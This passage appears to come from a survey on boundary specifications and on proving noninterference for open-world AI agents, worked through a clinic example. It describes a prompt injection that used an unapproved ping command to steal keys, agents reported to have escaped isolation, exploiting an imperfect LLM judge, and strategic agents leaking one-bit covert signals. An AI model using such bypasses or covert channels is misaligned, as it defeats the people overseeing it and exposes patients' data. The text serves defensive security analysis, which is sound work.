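A commenter replied that a blanket need not be a fixed set of regions. It can be any variable that makes the inside independent of the outside, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's surface, which is defined wherever the grasshopper goes. Demski withdrew his objection but still had a narrower concern. Critch needs causal facts to distinguish input from output, and variables that aren't tied to the underlying causal model may not supply them. Another commenter suggested building a higher-level causal model in which every intervention corresponds to one in the lower-level model.

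*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) describes an algorithm for finding boundaries that move. It labels each microscopic element as part of an object's inside, its boundary or its environment, and lets the labels change over time. An element on the inside cannot become part of the environment without first joining the boundary. Finding Markov blankets is computationally hard even when nothing moves, so the algorithm looks for a simplified description of the system that has this three-part structure. It assumes that Markov blankets are a good way to divide up the system.

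Information flow control has a related problem with labels that change during a run, as in Fenton's program. If events outside a person's boundary can move it, a specification has to treat that movement as a possible channel too.

### Boundaries in the model or in the world

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues raise a philosophical objection to the free-energy principle, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston that uses Markov blankets to explain how living things stay separate from their surroundings. They distinguish two meanings of the term. "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are features of a statistical model and show which variables a scientist can ignore. "Friston blankets" are supposed to be real boundaries in the world.

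Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics justifies only Pearl blankets. The claim that a blanket marks where an organism really ends depends mostly on further assumptions. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, goes further and denies that organisms have stable blankets at all, because living things continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries.

This objection applies less to Critch's definition than to Friston's. Critch's definition openly adds the assumption that the system makes decisions that preserve its own boundary, and a boundary can satisfy the definition even as its material is replaced. The objection still matters for AI safety because an AI system might find people by looking for blankets in its own model of the world. A different model might put the boundaries elsewhere, and a proof that the system respects them would hold only for the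 boundaries in the model. The seL4 theorem also depends on its model, but seL4's developers decide where one partition ends and the next begins.

People could likewise choose the boundaries. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* noted that property and town borders vary with law and custom, and suggested building systems around the boundaries the law already protects. davidad expected humans to help construct the AI system's model. Letting people choose answers much of the philosophical objection, but it gives up part of what made boundaries attractive, because Critch had hoped they would have a relatively objective meaning that very different minds could agree on.

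### Harm that leaves boundaries intact

Some harms never cross a boundary. A tumour, for example, grows inside a person's boundary. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* reports davidad's view that his approach could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer. An AI system could also use up the clean water without interfering with anyone's body. davidad agrees that protecting boundaries is not enough for safety and that clean air, clean water and a few other things would need their own specifications.

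Deception and manipulation are harder to add to such a list, because they use the senses as intended. If a fraudster talks someone out of their savings, every word goes through the passive boundary and infiltration is zero. A commenter on Lakin's post argued that it "doesn't help very much" to know that an attacker can hijack a mind only through its ordinary inputs. The commenter added that a mind trying to understand a hostile environment might build a model of it that takes over from within, without any forbidden signal crossing the boundary. The only simple defence the commenter saw was to take no input at all, possibly until the mind has matured enough to handle it, which amounts to applying Lampson's total isolation to a person.

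The formula can also fail to count physical violence as infiltration, depending on where the boundary lies. If P includes everything that happens at the skin, a knife becomes part of P before it reaches the organs, so infiltration can again be zero. Critch's requirement that the decision rule keep working covers a fatal stabbing, because a dead person no longer follows the rule. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a wound that heals or a lie that leaves its victim thinking normally, since in both cases the person goes on making decisions.

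## Obstacles to applying noninterference to open-world AI agents

Even if a boundary specification captured every harm that matters, someone would still have to prove that an AI system obeys it. Noninterference proofs rest on assumptions that an ordinary program can meet but that often fail for open-world agents, which deal with people, websites and services their designers do not control.

A clinic might use an AI agent to handle its correspondence. The agent reads patients' records, books appointments, writes to patients and insurers, and searches the web. The clinic wants a guarantee that a diagnosis reaches only the patient and the doctor.

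### A complete list of interfaces

A proof of noninterference covers only the channels in its model. Engineers can list these channels for a microkernel because the programs running on it can affect one another only through a limited set of calls and some shared hardware.

Nobody can write such a list for an agent with a web browser and a command line, because the agent can visit any address and combine programs in ways nobody has considered. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code. The program asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds, without asking. An attacker who hid instructions in a code file could use `ping` to steal a developer's keys. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate from one another and from the internet got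 around both restrictions, according to OpenAI and an outside evaluation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that such failures show incomplete enforcement and do not prove that containment is hopeless. It proposes complete mediation, in which every request, including those sent through a shared service, must pass a check that the agent cannot bypass.

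The check also has to work at a level where requests have a clear meaning. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that it makes little sense to write rules about a browser agent's clicks and keystrokes. They describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the agent's web requests, which show what the agent is doing to a website however it clicks.

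The clinic can therefore close the list by giving the agent only a few tools and checking every call. The agent then cannot do anything that needs another tool. Channels such as timing and power consumption remain outside the model, as they do for most ordinary programs.

### Labels before the data arrives

A noninterference theorem assumes that the labels are already assigned. In a payroll program, a programmer can declare the salary variable secret once, and that label applies wherever the program uses the variable.

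Whether a message is sensitive can depend on who sends it and who receives it. A taxi firm that receives "Tuesday at three" learns when to collect a patient. If the patient's employer receives the same words from a cancer hospital's address, the employer may infer that the patient is being treated for cancer. A policy that forbids sharing "sensitive" information depends on such context, which formal policy languages cannot express.

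The right permissions also depend on the task. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on one issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, which requires different permissions. By then the agent may have read text written by strangers, which could influence any attempt to work out the new permissions. Wiping the agent's context first is secure, but the agent then loses what it has learned.

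The most dependable approach is to label data by its source instead of its meaning, as FIDES does. Software can apply these labels without interpreting the content, but they will often be too strict, and someone still has to decide which label each source gets.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests automatically translating people's instructions into formal rules. A correct translation would match the instructions on every decision the system might face. No procedure can check this with certainty because instructions in ordinary language may be ambiguous, so the paper lists reliable translation as an open problem.

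The clinic could instead ask a second language model to judge each message. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that if such a judge is right 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%. If the judge's mistakes were independent, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts.

### Two comparable runs

To compare two runs that differ only in the secret, a tester can restart an ordinary program from the same memory.

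A clinic cannot rerun its AI agent under identical outside conditions with only a patient's diagnosis changed. If the agent gets an insurance quote for a patient with diabetes and then asks for one for the same patient without diabetes, the insurer has already seen the first request and may have changed its prices for other reasons.

Researchers who study how websites use personal data have the same difficulty, because they cannot inspect or reset an advertising company's computers. Tschantz and colleagues proved that sound detection of information flow is impossible in this setting. They also proved that interference is a causal effect, so they used statistical experiments instead.

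Guha and colleagues tested Google's advertisements with three user profiles, two identical and one slightly different. Comparing the identical profiles showed how much the advertisements varied by chance. A profile of a gay man received many more advertisements for nursing schools, a connection that someone reading the advertisements could easily have missed.

The clinic could run a similar experiment by inventing ten patients, giving five of them diabetes at random, and having the agent request travel insurance quotes for all ten without mentioning their health. Suppose the five with diabetes receive the five highest quotes. If the diagnosis made no difference, every group of five would be equally likely to receive them. There are 252 ways to choose five patients from ten, so the chance of this result would be 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. Tschantz and colleagues favour this calculation, called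 a permutation test, because it requires little knowledge of how the outside system works.

Such an experiment can give strong evidence of a leak, but it cannot show that there is none. The agent might leak only the diagnoses of famous patients, or only after reading a certain web page. A proof would cover these cases without replaying any runs, because it applies to all pairs of runs at once. But such a proof requires a program whose steps somebody can follow.

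### A component that nobody can check step by step

An unwinding proof needs a rule for which internal states look the same to the observer. For the two-bit machine, comparing the low bits was enough.

A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and changing one word of a patient's record may alter nearly all of them. Nobody knows how to separate the numbers that depend on the diagnosis from those that don't. A proof could treat two states as equivalent only if they are identical, but then any change to the record would make the states differ and the proof would fail. As Christodorescu and colleagues observe, an agent also has no fixed program to analyze in advance, because it in effect writes a new one for each task.

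The best reply is to design the system so that its security doesn't depend on proving anything about the model. The seL4 proof uses this approach for the programs it separates, and Garby and colleagues use it for language models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends it for agents generally and adds that the model may attack the checking software. That software must therefore withstand anything the model sends it, as an operating system must withstand a hostile program.

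Suppose the clinic's software marks everything the model writes after reading a record as readable only by the patient and the doctor, and checks this mark before sending any message. If the software is correct, no model can make it send the insurer a message written after reading the record, whether the model misunderstood the task, obeyed a stranger's email or pursued a goal of its own.

The guarantee is strong within the interfaces that the proof models, and it does not extend beyond them:

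| Event | Does the proof rule it out? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email persuades the model to send a record to an insurer | yes | The software checks the label, whatever the model has read |
| A newly trained model tries the same thing | yes | The proof covers every model |
| The agent tells a patient to take the wrong dose | no | The patient is allowed to read the message |
| The doctor shows the record to a friend | no | The doctor is outside the software |
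| The agent fails to reply, and the insurer guesses why | no | The theorem ignores whether a run finishes |

Similarly, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a way to prove that AI-written code, the software around a model, and containment measures meet precise specifications, but adds that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems behave.

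### A system that stays the same

A proof about one version of a machine may not apply to the next. Retraining can add behaviours, and connecting two secure components can create a leak, as it did with the two counters. An agent may even change during a task, because it reads the instructions for a new tool and acts on them. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to a program that loads new code while it runs, which has long been hard to secure.

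A proof that holds for every model still holds after retraining, because it already covers the new model. The clinic can also withdraw permissions without redoing the proof that certain actions are impossible, because a narrower set of permitted actions still excludes everything the wider set excluded. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts this as an advantage of explicit policies. A proof of secrecy may no longer hold after permissions are withdrawn, however, because removing behaviours can create a leak.

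New agents that bring their own rules are harder to deal with. In *Adaptive Security Policies*, Nielson, Hansen and Nielson (2020) let each agent keep its own lattice of labels. They aim to ensure that no agent ever observes information moving from a higher label to a lower one in its own lattice, even as other agents come and go.

In one example, agent A sends a secret to agent B, which moves to another location and passes the secret to agent C. Agent C moves to A's location and sends the secret back to A. A then stores it under a lower label in its lattice than before, even though no agent has broken its own rules.

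Two rules prevent this. An agent that moves may keep only data with its lowest label, and no agent may receive data under its lowest label. Agent B therefore cannot carry away anything it has received, but an agent also loses whatever others have sent it each time it moves.

Nielson and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee has limits. An agent cannot detect that a closed group of other agents has collected its data if they never show it any sign of this. Every agent must also be a program that passes a type check. A language model cannot pass one, so it would have to act through software that can.

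### Help that requires influence

Noninterference counts any difference that one party makes to another as a violation. This suits two kernel partitions that should have nothing to do with each other, but not a health service, where advice that makes no difference to a patient is useless. If an agent reminds a patient to take a pill and the patient takes it, the agent has influenced the patient, so a policy of zero influence would forbid the reminder.

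The clinic can allow the agent to influence patients along only one route, such as messages that a nurse has approved. This is an intransitive policy of the kind that Rushby formalized, and the clinic could prove that its software enforces it. But a true warning and a false one sent along that route both change what the patient does, so the proof can't distinguish them and the nurse has to judge which is true.

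The clinic could restrict the agent's output further by letting it only choose one of eight leaflets that somebody has checked. Checking the leaflets matters more than limiting the choice to three bits, since even a one-bit answer could decide whether a patient agrees to an operation. Likewise, limiting how much secret information leaks may not limit the damage.

### One bit from a medical record

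Schroeder de Witt makes this argument about Lampson's confinement problem, in which a service might hide a customer's data in its bill. He supposes the service and its owner are strategic, meaning they can reason about which information is worth sending and how the other will interpret it.

Suppose the clinic hires a company whose agent books appointments. The agent reads the patient's 1,000-character (8,000-bit) record, but the company sees only the appointment time. If two times suit everybody equally well, the agent's choice between them can reveal one bit of the record to the company. An auditor could correctly report that no booking leaks more than 1/8,000 of a record.

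| The agent's choice depends on | What the company could learn | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| The last digit of the patient's phone number, because of a programming error | Whether the number is odd or even | almost none |
| Whether the patient has HIV, because the agent chose this fact | The diagnosis | the patient could lose a job |

The auditor's figure is the same in both cases. To use the bit, the company must know which fact the bit refers to. Ordinarily the two sides would have to agree on that fact beforehand. Schroeder de Witt argues that agents with enough common knowledge may both settle on the same fact without exchanging a message, just as two people who get separated in an unfamiliar city may both go to the main station.

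In his view, a limit on leaked information supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three further conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The two sides lack the shared knowledge they would need to single out a harmful fact.
- The channel's remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact, which is the average number of bits needed to report it.

The third condition is stricter than it looks. If 1 in 200 patients has HIV, reporting whether a patient has it takes on average

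`−(1/200) log₂(1/200) − (199/200) log₂(199/200) ≈ 0.045 bits`

A patient's HIV status contains little information on average because nearly all patients are HIV-negative. A complete list for 1,000 patients would take about 45 bits, so a channel limited to a tenth of a bit per patient could still carry everyone's status over many bookings.

Even a limit below the entropy of the complete list may be too high. Naming one of 1,000 patients takes about ten bits, so 20 bits are enough to expose two. One bit is enough to reveal whether the mayor has HIV. The clinic would have to apply the condition to the smallest fact that could do serious damage, and it may not be able to think of every such fact. Schroeder de Witt similarly writes that limiting harm would require the channel to carry almost no information about the harmful fact, which for a strategic sender means removing the channel.

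He accepts that the older reasoning still works when harm is spread over many bits. Suppose a thief needs a patient's four-digit PIN, which the bank chose at random, and has one guess. Without help, the thief has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. One bit from the agent lets the thief choose between two guesses, which raises the chance to at most 2 in 10,000, however the agent chooses the bit.

The argument also applies to ordinary programs. Schroeder de Witt writes that an ordinary program has no reason to prefer one part of a record to another, but its author may have one. Bob could have written his document viewer to report a single damaging fact about the payroll, and the owner of Lampson's service had the same opportunity. Measuring leaks by the damage they do is also not new. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that quantitative information flow, a branch of the theory that measures leaks,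 already values them by their usefulness to an attacker.

A learned agent might be able to choose the fact after reading the record. In advance, a Trojan horse's author has to decide what to look for, and an analyst who measures leaks has to decide what an attacker would value. The evidence that agents can choose in this way is still indirect. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models converged on the same conventions in coordination games and describes the findings as consistent with his assumptions.

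He expects better monitoring to help less than designing systems so that whatever leaks cannot cause unacceptable harm. The clinic could remove the bit altogether by letting the patient choose between the two times, which is Lampson's masking. Schroeder de Witt is concerned with cases where the customer cannot make the choice. The clinic would then have to limit what the company could do with a diagnosis, for example by hiring a company that has no dealings with patients' employers.

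### What a verified world model would have to add

A guarantee about harm has to cover what happens after a message leaves the software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes guarantees with three parts. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification describes what must be true of the system, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The verifier's result may be a proof or a limit on a probability. The world model needs only as much detail as the specification requires.

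Proving that a clinic's software never leads to an insurer learning a diagnosis or a patient coming to harm could require many facts about the world outside the software. What the insurer learns depends on whom the doctor talks to, and harm to the patient depends on medicine and on how people respond to advice. A proof about the software alone requires none of these facts because it covers only what the software sends.

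A modeller who is unsure how a patient will respond can include every plausible response. If none leads to an overdose in the model, the real response won't either, provided the model includes it. But including every plausible behaviour can hide an information leak, a problem known as the refinement paradox. Suppose a caller asks whether a patient is in the cancer ward, and the model allows the receptionist to answer yes or no whatever the truth is. The caller learns nothing from the answer in the model, but does learn where the patient is if the real receptionist always tells the truth.

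A world model for secrecy would therefore have to specify how likely the receptionist is to give each answer, or the proof would have to hold however the receptionist chooses between them. The model would also have to include every route by which the secret could reach the insurer. This is the problem of listing all the interfaces again, but now the list has to cover everything around the clinic.

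Verification can show only that a conclusion follows from the world model. Someone has to test by observation whether the model fits the world, and the people it describes may change their behaviour once the agent starts writing to them. The clinic's software is easier to keep consistent with its proof, because engineers can read the code and recheck it before they install a new version.
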